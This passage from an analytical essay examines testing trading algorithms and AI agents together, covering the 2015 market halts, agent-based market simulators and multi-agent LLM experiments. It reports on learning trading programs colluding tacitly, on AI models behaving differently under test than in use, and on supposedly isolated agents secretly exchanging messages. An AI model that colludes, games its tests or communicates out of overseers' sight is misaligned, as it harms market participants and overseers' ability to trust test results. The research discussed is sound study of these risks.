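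The band works even if nobody knows why the price is falling. In the notation used for replay, testing means predicting the live outcome *F*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) from what is known about the separate *x*'s, while the band depends only on the price that comes out of *F*. It therefore responds in the same way to a volume loop, a rush by market makers to reduce inventory, a mistyped order or an algorithm that nobody has written yet. A pause also interrupts any loop that depends on trades in that share, because no sale can move its price during the pause. Slower buyers get time to find out whether there is bad news, as they may have done during the five-second pause of 2010.

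But the programs restart with the same rules, so if few buyers have arrived, the loop gain is as high as before and the fall resumes. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market* (2019) explains that the pauses are meant to allow more fundamental price moves, and the bands to catch mistakes and momentary gaps in liquidity. Because the reference price follows the market, the bands limit how fast a price falls but not how far. A share that loses 1 percent a minute can fall 26 percent in half an hour without leaving a 5 percent band, because it is never much more than 3 percent below its five-minute average.

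### Repeated halts on 24 August 2015

According to Wilson and colleagues, the new system had worked well for trouble in single shares but had never been tested in a market-wide crisis. On Monday 24 August 2015, share prices around the world fell before trading began in New York. There were 1,278 pauses under limit up-limit down that day, compared with 39 on a typical day.

Most of the pauses involved exchange-traded products, chiefly funds like SPY. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,058 pauses in 327 such products. Since 80 percent of all exchange-traded products had no pause, the trouble was concentrated in funds that stopped repeatedly. Trading in the PowerShares S&P 500 Low Volatility fund stopped five times between 9:30:35 and 10:00. Three of the four trading periods between those stops lasted exactly 15 seconds, which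 suggests that the price was already at its limit when trading resumed.

Many of the pauses interrupted a recovery. BlackRock's *US Equity Market Structure* (2015), a fund manager's account, reports 773 pauses at the upper limit and 505 at the lower. The price bands help explain this. Before 9:45, a fund could fall from $100 to $90 in moments without leaving its 10 percent band. After 9:45 the band narrowed to 5 percent, so if buyers came back all at once, the price could rise only to $94.50 before a pause. If the fund reopened there, the next limit was $99.23. Returning to $100 would therefore have taken two pauses and more than ten minutes. Wilson and colleagues report that 88 percent of the pauses at the upper limit came after the bands narrowed.

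Pauses in one security also disrupted trading in others. Market makers value a fund using the prices of the shares it holds. In Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016), Mary Jo White, then head of the SEC, explains that orderly trading in a fund depends on a working market for its holdings. Some market makers withdrew because they could not price the funds while many of those shares were paused or not yet open. Fund prices then fell further and reached their own limits.

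The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger, although a basket of the S&P 500's shares at current prices had lost 8 percent. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) attributes this to how the index is calculated. The index uses prices from each share's main exchange, and on volatile days the NYSE opens its shares partly by hand, which takes longer. By 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies it lists. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest, so its official loss reached only 5.2 percent. The NYSE's careful opening procedure had probably kept the circuit breaker from triggering.

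The breaker still had an effect. Market makers told the NYSE's researchers that they had held back partly because they feared a market-wide halt, which might have left them holding shares for an unknown time. Others could not send more orders because they had reached the risk limits that the market access rule requires. Some firms' programs apparently treated the extreme prices as faulty data and shut down. Each of these safeguards makes sense for the firm or exchange that uses it, but that morning they removed buyers just as small investors' stop-loss orders were adding to the selling.

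The halts don't explain everything. QQQ, a popular fund that follows the Nasdaq 100, also lost nearly 80 percent of its usual liquidity and traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, even though all the stocks it holds had opened on time at 9:30. The NYSE pointed this out and had an interest in doing so, because critics blamed its late openings, but the opening times are on record.

The exchanges and the SEC then repaired the system. If a security has no opening trade, its first reference price is now the previous day's close, instead of the midpoint between a bid and an offer that might both be far from any sensible price. Analysis cited by Wilson and colleagues suggested that this change could prevent 80 to 90 percent of the spurious pauses. The SEC (2017) also considered a new reopening process, which one commenter expected to reduce the chance of a second pause immediately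 after the first.

### Can halts replace interaction tests?

One could argue that price bands make it unnecessary to test algorithms together before deployment. Such tests would require access to secret code and more combinations than anyone could run, while a halt requires neither. Harmful interaction also seems to be rare, and the sudden price swings of 2010, 2014 and 2015 mostly reversed within minutes or hours. On this view, money spent on elaborate simulations would do more good if exchanges spent it on better halts.

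The argument is right about priorities. Tests can't cover every algorithm a program will meet, so a market that relied on tests alone would have no protection against the combinations testers missed. Halts also catch plain errors, which pass through the same order book and can do as much damage.

But a halt comes after the price has moved, and a later reversal doesn't help an investor who has already traded at a bad price. On 24 August 2015, with the bands in force, 657 securities fell more than 20 percent below their previous close. Halts also protect only the markets that have them. In 2014 the futures exchange had circuit breakers but the electronic markets for Treasury securities did not, even though futures and Treasury prices followed each other within about five milliseconds.

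The history of limit up-limit down is a reason to test for interaction. A price band is a program that reacts to other programs, and this one worked when one share was in trouble but failed in part when hundreds were. Its designers learned this from a live crisis. They could have learned some of it earlier by simulating many funds and their holdings falling together at the opening, and the narrowing of the bands at 9:45 would have been among the easier faults to find. An exchange could run such a test without any firm's secret code because it knows its own halting rules, though it would still have to make assumptions about how traders behave when they expect a halt.

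## Agent-based market simulation as a test

An agent-based simulation is an artificial market in which many programmed traders send orders to one order book and react to what happens there. The tester replaces the recorded orders *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ used in replay with rules that produce new ones, so the other traders can respond to algorithm 1 and to one another. Most of the difficulties come from having to write those rules.

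### How a simulator works

David Byrd, Maria Hybinette and Tucker Balch introduced ABIDES, an open-source simulator, in 2019. Balch and colleagues used it for both of their experiments with large orders, the one that replayed the market and the one in which the market reacted. In ABIDES, one program acts as the exchange and each trader is a separate program. The programs communicate only through messages, in a format similar to Nasdaq's, so a trader can learn about the others only from what the exchange publishes.

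The simulator keeps all messages in a queue, sorted by delivery time. It delivers the earliest one, lets the recipient respond, and adds the response to the queue. Each message arrives after two delays, one for the sender's computing and one for the network, and the tester can set both.

These delays can determine who loses money. Suppose the exchange fills a large sale at time zero and announces it to everyone. Messages to or from the exchange take 1 millisecond for market maker A, 2 for the seller and 5 for market maker B. If all three respond immediately, A's cancellation reaches the exchange at 2 milliseconds, the seller's next order at 4 and B's cancellation at 10. When the second order arrives, A has withdrawn its bids but B has not, so the order trades with B's. In a simulator without delays, both market makers could have cancelled in time.

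Background agents, the traders that make up the rest of the market, can be very simple. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder introduced zero-intelligence agents in 1993. These agents sent random orders within fixed limits, and some could not send an order that would immediately lose them money. Gode and Sunder used the agents to show that a market's rules can allocate goods efficiently even if the traders have no strategy.

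The agents in Balch and colleagues' reacting market were slightly more sophisticated, because each received a noisy signal of the share's value. The true value moved at random but tended to return to a long-run average, for which a standard formula is

*v*ₜ = *κμ* + (1 − *κ*)*v*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ.

Here *v* is the value, *μ* its long-run average, *κ* the speed of return (between 0 and 1) and *u* a random shock. If *μ* is $10, *κ* is 0.1 and the current value is $9, the next value will be $9.10 on average. This gives the simulated price a level to return to after a fall. To reproduce the slow arrival of long-term buyers on 6 May 2010, a tester would have to make the agents' signals much noisier during a crash. Otherwise the market may recover too easily.

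Balch and colleagues ran each trial twice, once with the algorithm and once without, using the same random numbers. In ABIDES, each agent has its own stream of random numbers, which starts from a number called a seed. Two runs with the same seeds are identical until the algorithm places its first order.

Using the same random seeds for runs with and without the algorithm greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose the price after ten minutes varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 cents, and the tester wants to measure the algorithm's average effect to within a standard error of a quarter of a cent. With independent seeds, this takes 12,800 runs with the algorithm and 12,800 without it. If matched seeds give the two prices in each pair a correlation of 0.99, 128 pairs are enough. The correlation falls as reactions spread through the market, so the method helps most in the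 first minutes after an order.

The tester also has to calibrate the simulated market by adjusting the number and settings of the background agents until its prices share known statistical patterns with real ones. One pattern is heavy tails: extreme price changes are much more common than the normal distribution predicts. Under that distribution, a daily change of five standard deviations would occur about once in 7,000 years. Another pattern is volatility clustering, in which large price changes tend to follow other large ones.

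### Testing one algorithm, a changing mix and several firms together

A firm can add its algorithm to a calibrated simulated market and compare matched runs with and without it, as Balch and colleagues did with a single order. Besides the algorithm's profit, the firm would measure the spread, the number of waiting orders and the largest fall in price in each run.

The background agents must be able to react in the way the firm is worried about. Zero-intelligence agents don't trade more because volume has risen. An execution algorithm that sells in proportion to market volume would therefore cause little hot-potato trading among them, and the firm might wrongly conclude that the volume loop was harmless.

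Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman's *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017) uses two kinds of background agents. Zero-intelligence agents ignore the order book, while the others use the orders in it to predict which prices will lead to trades. Wang and Wellman found that a spoofer could push prices in the desired direction when agents that used the book were present. Spoofing would look harmless in a simulation where every background agent ignored the book, because false orders can't mislead traders that never look at them.

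The firm can also keep its algorithm the same and vary the other traders. In the earlier example, each market maker sells 50 contracts when the price falls by one tick, and net sales of 2,000 contracts lower the price by another tick. The firm wants to add a program that sells 200 contracts per tick of decline, which always adds 0.1 to the loop gain. The table shows the total fall, in ticks, that follows an initial fall of one tick.

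| Market makers | Loop gain without the program | Total fall | Loop gain with the program | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 0.85 | 6.7 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 10.0 | 1.00 | no limit |

If the firm calibrates its simulator to a typical day with 20 market makers, the program looks fairly safe. The firm would learn more by testing how far market conditions can differ from that day before a price fall no longer dies out.

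*High Frequency Trading Strategies, Market Fragility and Price Spikes* (2019), by Frank McGroarty, Ash Booth and colleagues, describes a simulator for exploring trading strategies and cites the MiFID II requirements as a reason for building it. The simulated market had five types of trader, and its statistics resembled those of order data from Chi-X, a European exchange. It also produced occasional extreme price moves. Reasonable changes to the settings made little difference to the results, which is good evidence that they don't depend on one particular choice of settings. But a tester also needs to try extreme settings, such as half the market makers leaving at once.

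The most direct test puts several firms' real programs in the same simulated market. The three programs in the earlier example, which passed every test in pairs but failed as a group, would fail here within a few simulated minutes. Some runs would also need to include a large seller or a thin order book, because the programs may never start the feedback loop under ordinary conditions.

A joint test also reduces the number of combinations to try. Suppose 20 programs cause a crash together. The operator can remove one program and run the market again. If the market still crashes, the operator leaves that program out, and otherwise puts it back. Repeating this for each program takes 20 runs and leaves a smaller group that still causes a crash, without trying all 1,048,555 possible groups of two or more. But this works only if the full group causes a crash. A program that buys when prices fall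 could prevent one, and a dangerous combination among the other 19 would then go unnoticed until that program's owner switched it off.

### Reproducing the Flash Crash

Mark Paddrik, Roy Hayes and colleagues simulated the E-mini market in *An Agent Based Model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (2012). They used the groups of traders that Kirilenko and colleagues had found in the exchange's records, including high-frequency traders, market makers, and longer-term buyers and sellers. All the traders were modeled as zero-intelligence agents. The groups differed in how fast they sent orders and where in the book they placed them. Each group's share of trading was consistent with its share in the real market.

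Paddrik and colleagues validated the model by comparing its price changes and volatility with those of the real market. They then simulated the very large sale that was the leading explanation of the crash, and concluded that their experiments confirmed this explanation.

The experiments support the claim that a large sale can cause such a crash in a market with these groups of traders, but they don't rule out other causes, so "confirmed" is too strong. A model of the futures market alone can't test whether arbitrage with the stock market broke down. The validation also checked only general price patterns, which a model can match without behaving correctly in a crash. Still, the result is useful for testing because none of the simulated traders had to malfunction, or even have a clever strategy, for the price to collapse.

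In 2011, J. Doyne Farmer and Spyros Skouras wrote *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading* for the British government's Foresight project. The review compared trading strategies to species that compete with, depend on or prey on one another, and called for large-scale simulations of this ecology to build a better theory of markets. It did not represent government policy.

Farmer and Skouras thought any such simulation must include execution algorithms, automated investment strategies, high-frequency traders and algorithmic market makers. They warned against treating all high-frequency traders alike, since some strategies help the market and others harm it. Trading in the Treasury market on 15 October 2014 later supported the warning, because programs from the same group of fast trading firms traded against each other. A simulator that puts all high-frequency traders in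 one class, like that of Paddrik and colleagues, would not capture this.

Farmer and Skouras's proposal depended on regulators measuring how many traders used each type of strategy, both to calibrate the simulations and to develop real-time warning signals. The measurements would need constant updating because a strategy usually earns less as more traders adopt it, and its users then change or replace it.

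### Simulators that learn from order data

Some newer simulators use a neural network trained on recorded orders instead of agents with handwritten rules. In *MarS* (2025), Junjie Li, Yang Liu and colleagues built one around what they call a large market model. Their network generates each order from the orders before it, much as a language model generates the next word. Users can insert their own orders, which the network takes into account when generating later ones.

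This avoids the need to guess what each kind of trader does, but because one network produces everybody's orders, a tester can't double the number of market makers or tighten their inventory limits. The network also learns only from the reactions in its training data. Nigmatulin and colleagues found that the networks they tested produced realistic ordinary trading but unrealistic reactions to large orders.

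Other developers have focused on speed. Valentin Mohl, Sascha Frey and colleagues released *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025), which runs on graphics processors and can train several trading programs at once. They reported that it trained programs up to 240 times as fast as earlier software on the same hardware. They demonstrated it by training an execution program and a market-making program together on a year of data containing 400 million orders. Faster simulators let a tester try many more mixes of traders, which matters when only a few mixes are dangerous.

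Testers can also use LLMs as the traders. *Agentic Trading* cites StockSim, a simulator with both order-by-order trading and a simpler mode. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira instructed LLM agents to act as different types of traders, such as value investors, momentum traders (who buy after prices rise) and market makers, and let them trade with one another through an order book. The market produced bubbles and reacted slowly to news. Lopez-Lira also warned that agents built on similar models and prompts could respond similarly and make a real market less stable.

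LLM agents are slow, though. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) used them to stress-test a digital token designed to hold a fixed value. The agents could react differently to news of a missing reserve and news of a minor software fix, and those playing attackers could discover strategies that the designers had not specified. But each simulation step took 45 to 90 seconds. If a step stood for one minute of stock trading, simulating a trading day would take five to ten hours. The researchers therefore ran their large experiments with agents that copied the LLMs' statistical behaviour at a thousandth of the cost, but these agents can't invent new attacks.

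### Traders that learn from one another

A learning agent changes its behaviour in response to results, so a test of its behaviour today may not describe it next month. Many researchers study such agents with Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation. After taking action *a* in situation *s* and earning a reward *r*, it updates the entry:

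*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

The learning rate *α* sets how much the latest result counts. The term max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the value of the best action in the next situation, and *γ* sets the weight given to future rewards. The program usually chooses the action with the highest value but sometimes tries another.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put several trading programs with private information about an asset's value in one simulated market. Competition should make the programs trade heavily on that information, which moves the price towards the true value and reduces their profits. Instead, they learned to trade less and earned more than they would have by competing, although they had no agreement, no means of communication and no instruction to collude.

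Dou and colleagues identified two ways this happens. In one, each program holds back as long as the price suggests that the others are doing the same. If the price moves too far, the programs trade aggressively for a while, which makes holding back the more profitable choice. This works only if random trading by others doesn't hide that signal.

The other way is through biased learning, which still occurs when prices are noisy. Suppose a restrained order reliably earns $8, while an aggressive one earns $110 or loses $90 with equal probability, for an average of $10. For simplicity, the program considers only immediate profit. It starts with the correct estimate of $10 for the aggressive order and a learning rate of 0.5. If its first aggressive order loses $90, the estimate drops to −$40, and the program switches to restrained orders. It will then rarely try the aggressive order again, so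 the mistake can last. If all the programs learn this way, they all become less competitive without responding to one another's restraint.

The market in the study was far simpler than a real exchange, and real firms may not use learning programs like these. But the result still matters for designing a joint test. The speculators caused no crash, so they would pass a test that checks only for crashes. They did make prices less informative and leave other traders with worse deals, so the operator must also measure how close prices come to the true value and who profits.

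### The Bank of England on AI traders

Central bankers have started to take up the idea of testing AI traders together. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. He discussed AI trading in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech he gave in a personal capacity. Kitco (2024) reported that Hall said traders needed to test AI models extensively against each other before using them. Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis* quotes his fear of an "increasingly brittle and highly correlated financial market".

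Hall later explained the fear about correlation at an event described in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*. Human traders can't take in everything, so each uses different information and interprets it differently. AI systems with fewer such limits might reach the same conclusion and all trade in the same direction. He saw a need for a mix of trading models. But a mix isn't automatically safe, since different rules drove the Amazon prices into the millions, so a regulator would have to simulate the mix to find out whether it is safe.

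In *Agents of change* (June 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for less risky work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same triggers could make prices swing more in a crisis, especially if their goals drift from those their owners intended. For Breeden, the question is no longer only whether each firm uses its models well, but "whether the system can also observe and contain their resulting behaviours".

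In Project Logos, the Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements are observing LLM agents in a simulated market. According to Breeden, the aim is to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding, where many traders follow the same course. She also wants such work to examine possible remedies, including giving agents goals that reflect public policy and adding switches that would stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She mentioned a possible "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulation of how its participants interact, which resembles what Farmer and Skouras had proposed 15 years earlier.

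A switch that turns off AI traders needs its own simulation. On 24 August 2015, safeguards removed buyers when the market was short of them. If AI agents supplied much of the liquidity, switching them all off could deepen a fall that halting all trading would interrupt.

In November 2026, Hall again warned that AI trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). A year earlier, Hall had told members of Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). An October 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA found that 80 percent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried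 out.

### Secret code

Firms keep their trading programs secret, but they can test them together without sharing any code. Each firm can run its program on its own computers and connect it to a simulated exchange, sending only orders, as in live trading. Breeden points to the Bank's stress exercises as a precedent, with people instead of programs. The Bank has run these in several rounds, in which financial firms decide how to act as they learn what the others have done.

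If firms refuse to take part, a regulator can build imitations of their algorithms from trading records that identify each account. These imitations may be wrong in conditions the original algorithms never traded in. A tester can partly compensate by searching for the rival algorithms that would do the most damage, instead of guessing which ones exist. If only unrealistic rivals cause a crash, the result is reassuring even if the tester has no firm's code.

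### Different models that fit the same data

Two simulators can match the same price records and still make different predictions about a crash. Take two hypothetical simulated markets. In market A, trend followers respond to each $1 fall by selling enough to lower the price by another $1.10, while bargain hunters buy enough to raise it by $1.00. In market B, the figures are $0.30 and $0.20. Both have a net loop gain of 0.1, so an initial fall of $1 becomes about $1.11 in either market. If the bargain hunters reach their inventory limits and stop buying, the fall grows to about $1.43 in market B, but in market A the loop gain rises to 1.1, so the fall doesn't stop.

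Donovan Platt and Tim Gebbie found a similar problem in *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2018). They could calibrate the settings that describe how the market works. The traders' behaviour matters most for a test of interaction, but many different settings for it fitted the data about equally well, even in models that reproduced the familiar statistical patterns.

Records that identify accounts can help a tester choose between the models, because both groups trade far more in market A than in market B. Regulators have such records, as the study of the Flash Crash showed. A tester who still can't choose should run the algorithm in all of the models. If it causes trouble in only some, the tester knows what to measure next, in this case how much the bargain hunters can still buy.

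### Rare events and changing rules

Since there aren't hundreds of flash crashes to check a simulator against, a regulator could calibrate it to the days before one crash, hold every setting fixed, add only the large sale and the thin order book, and compare the result with the crash itself. Matching the low point alone would prove little, so the simulator should also reproduce details such as how many contracts the high-frequency traders held and when they sold them. The regulator should then test it on a different crisis without changing the traders' rules.

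Simulations can also be checked against changes in market rules, which exchanges make much more often than crashes occur. Eric Bonabeau (2002) described an agent-based model of Nasdaq built before the exchange switched from fractions of a dollar to cents. In the model, a smaller price step could widen the spread. Hendrik Bessembinder (2003) found that quoted spreads narrowed substantially after the switch. One wrong result doesn't discredit every simulation, but a regulator should ask for a simulator's record on such forecasts before relying on it to approve anything.

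### Traders that adapt to the test

A firm that knows how the background agents behave can adjust its program until it passes the test, much as a program can learn to exploit a flaw in a backtest. AI systems may do this without anyone intending it. Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. To counter this, an operator can keep some background agents secret, change them between tests, and compare an algorithm's live orders with its orders in the simulator.

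The other traders will adapt too once a new algorithm is live. Wang and Wellman therefore let their background agents choose new strategies after the spoofer arrived. Fewer of them then used the order book to predict prices, but in most of the simulated markets enough still did for spoofing to work. A test with fixed background agents would have measured only the spoofer's effect before the others adapted. However, this method finds the strategies traders might eventually settle on, so it can miss a crash that happens while they are still adapting.

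### What a pass would establish

If a regulator simulates 7,500 independent trading days with a group of algorithms and no crash occurs, a standard statistical rule allows 95 percent confidence that the chance of a crash is below 3/7,500 a day, or about one crash in ten years of trading. This is far more evidence than a pilot trade or a few stressful days of recorded data can provide. But the figure applies only to the simulated market, with the program versions, background agents and range of conditions the regulator chose. If real market makers withdraw sooner than the simulated ones, running another 7,500 days won't reveal it.

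A pass therefore rules out only particular failures. For example, it can show that these programs don't start a volume loop with each other when the order book is as thin as it was on 6 May 2010, provided the background agents can take part in such a loop. The programs could still be unsafe with a rival's next release, or in a market whose traders react in ways no one has modelled.

A crash in the simulator is easier to interpret than a pass. The operator can trace the messages to see which order set off which response, and each firm can then check whether its live program would respond the same way. If it would, the danger is real even if the rest of the simulated market is crude. A regulator could reasonably require firms to explain such a crash before deployment, while still requiring limits and trading halts when the programs pass.

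## AI agents tested singly and deployed together

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually an LLM, to carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Before releasing a model, its developer typically gives it a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. Other companies then build agents on the model, and these agents interact with agents built on rival models. A shopping agent may bargain with a shop's sales agent, or a research agent may read a page that another agent wrote.

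In the notation used for replay, *x*₁ is now what the developer's agent does, and *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ are the web pages, files and scripted replies the developer has prepared. The test measures *F*(*x*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ), while users will get *F*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ). The AI test is weaker than the trading test in one respect, because a market recording shows what real competitors did on a real day, whereas a fixed set of tasks may involve no other agents.

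Testing an AI model also covers less of what is eventually deployed than testing a trading algorithm does. The PRA expects a bank to test each variation of an algorithm separately, whereas an AI developer tests a model before its business customers add their own instructions, tools and data.

More than 40 researchers examined the risks of AI systems interacting in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They wrote that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. As far as they knew, security testing of the most advanced models covered only individual systems.

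OpenAI's 2026 account of a security incident is broadly consistent with this. The company says its agents are meant to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings, though for some samples it lets a model delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. This covers teamwork among a developer's own agents, but not encounters with agents that have different owners and aims.

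Testers can also be wrong to assume that agents are isolated. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Such contact matters even to a tester who cares only about single agents. If 1,200 independent runs show no failure, the statistical rule used earlier for simulated trading days puts the failure rate below 3/1,200, or 0.25 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the agents have been sharing information, the runs aren't independent and the rule doesn't apply.

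### The argument against relying on separate tests

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, as the simulated speculators did when they learned to trade less. The report lists seven risk factors for these failures, of which network effects and destabilising dynamics are closest to what happens among trading algorithms.

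Network effects arise from the way agents are connected, so an agent can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm across the network. To illustrate this, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model tried to answer ten factual questions about the original article. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was spread evenly, each rewrite lost about 6 percent of what was left, which a tester might accept in a single rewrite. Newer models probably lose less than GPT-3.5, but small losses still compound in a long enough chain.

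A chain of rewrites has no feedback, because the eighth version doesn't affect the first. Hammond and colleagues discuss feedback loops under destabilising dynamics, with the Flash Crash as their case study. They see speed as the crash's distinguishing feature. In their account, competition forces firms to use programs that act much faster than the people supervising them, so people have little time to react.

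In a note on the case, they add that instability can come from agents with similar strategies reacting to the same signals. They expect this to get worse if a handful of AI models make decisions for very many agents, and among other remedies they suggest using a greater variety of models. Variety would help against shared flaws, since a mistake in one model would affect fewer agents. But it wouldn't necessarily prevent feedback between agents, since the two Amazon sellers used different rules and feedback still drove up their prices.

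Hammond and colleagues also argue that it isn't enough to align each agent, meaning to make it act on its owner's values and preferences. Capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives could still produce a disaster together. The market makers whose inventory limits deepened a price fall are a milder example.

Chiodo and Müller (2025), in an early concept paper, *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, stress a different difficulty, which is that people who deploy an algorithm often can't find out which other algorithms are operating in the same place. In their most useful example, every electricity supplier controls its customers' car chargers and switches them on when demand is lowest. If all the suppliers calculate that this will be at 2 a.m., the chargers start together and may overload the grid. A supplier that tested its program against last month's demand would have missed this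 risk, because the data would have shown low demand at that hour.

Some of the other examples cited for testing trading algorithms together are weaker. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes because a technician had failed to copy new code to a server, so the firm's system kept repeating orders it had already completed. A thorough check of the firm's own system could have caught this without running any rival's program.

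Chiodo and Müller propose registers of algorithms, licences for those who develop and deploy them, and monitoring. They also point out that halving the number of systems cuts the number of interactions to about a quarter. This is right for pairs, but the danger doesn't necessarily shrink in proportion. The Amazon spiral involved only one pair, and if each remaining system does twice as much business, the loop gain may be as high as before.

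Both papers establish that testing agents separately can miss harm from their interaction, but neither measures how often this happens. Measuring that requires experiments that compare agents alone with agents in groups.

### Experiments with groups of agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) directly compared AI agents tested alone with agents tested together. They adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. Each AI agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

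For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose songs without any information about the others, and 16 groups of 720 agents took turns choosing. Each agent in a group saw how many recommendations every song had received from earlier agents in that group. Eight of the groups also saw the songs sorted by popularity. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

The researchers measured unpredictability by comparing each song's share of the recommendations across groups of agents running the same model. If a song gets 2 percent in one group and 9 percent in another, the difference is 7 percentage points. The measure is the average of these differences over all songs and pairs of groups. Randomly splitting the agents that chose independently into two halves gave a value close to zero. A tester who ran the independent test twice would have got nearly the same ranking both times and could reasonably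 have called the model's preferences stable.

With all 13 models, groups of agents running the same model came to favour different songs once they saw the counts. When the titles were in random order, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did in 12 of the models. When the titles were sorted by popularity, this was true of all 13. Each recommendation raises a song's count, and the higher count attracts more recommendations.

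On average, the groups moved about nine times as far from independent judgment as people had in the original experiment when titles were in random order, and about four times as far when titles were sorted. The comparison is rough because the people downloaded songs while the agents read lyrics. More capable models were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human result with sorted titles, so newer models may herd less. Still, the counts made every model's choices less predictable, and testing the agents independently did not reveal this.

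Groups can also develop preferences that their members lack. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) described this among agents that seemed unbiased when tested alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to four models and eleven pairs of words. In the game it used, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its most recent rounds, and the game usually continues until the whole group uses one word.

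A conventional test for bias would look at an agent's first choice, before it has any memories. In groups of 24 agents, this first choice poorly predicted which word the group would settle on. Some groups strengthened their members' initial preference, some developed a preference when their members had none at first, and some settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. When choosing between "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical initial tendencies, but in groups, two of the models settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

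The game rewards only agreement, so it may exaggerate how strongly agents influence one another in ordinary work. But it isolates the mechanism, because the agents' rules stay fixed during the game and only their memories of encounters change. Similarly, the high-frequency traders of 2010 behaved much as usual, but the orders they encountered were different.

Microsoft researchers built a more realistic setting. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents, searched, exchanged messages, made offers and paid. A customer gained only if the purchase included everything on its list:

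customer's gain = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, the value is $40, so a customer who pays $16 for a suitable meal gains $24, and one who pays $16 for an unsuitable meal loses $16.

The best models came close to the highest possible total gain when a perfect search tool gave them the three best matches. With a realistic search tool, giving agents 100 results instead of three reduced customers' total gain by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

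The agents also strongly preferred whichever offer arrived first. They accepted the first of three offers 60 to 100 percent of the time, which gave quick businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. Yet the most capable models had shown almost no preference for businesses at the top of a search list. Testing them with a fixed list would have missed their bias toward first offers, which appeared only when offers arrived one after another.

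Bansal and colleagues compared their markets with simple decision rules, such as always buying the cheapest matching meal, and not with tests of single agents, so the study can't show how well single-agent scores predict a market's results. A developer who knew to look for the first-offer bias could find it by testing one agent with three scripted sellers. But scripted sellers wouldn't show the consequences, because real businesses would learn that a fast answer wins more customers than a low price and would invest in answering faster, much as trading firms compete on speed. The simulated businesses didn't learn either, so the bias could do more harm in a lasting market than it did in the experiment.

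### Predicting a group from one agent

A recent result challenges the view that single-agent tests can't predict how groups behave. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated 1,000 agents on a social network. A few agents first shared a political post. Each of the others was given the number of accounts it followed that had shared the post, and decided whether to share it. An agent that declined got another chance whenever that number rose.

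The researchers then tried to predict how far posts would spread by questioning one agent at a time. They measured *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability that an agent shares a post when *m* of the *k* accounts it follows have done so. If the number of sharing accounts rises one at a time, the probability that the agent has shared by the time it reaches *m* is

*P*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).

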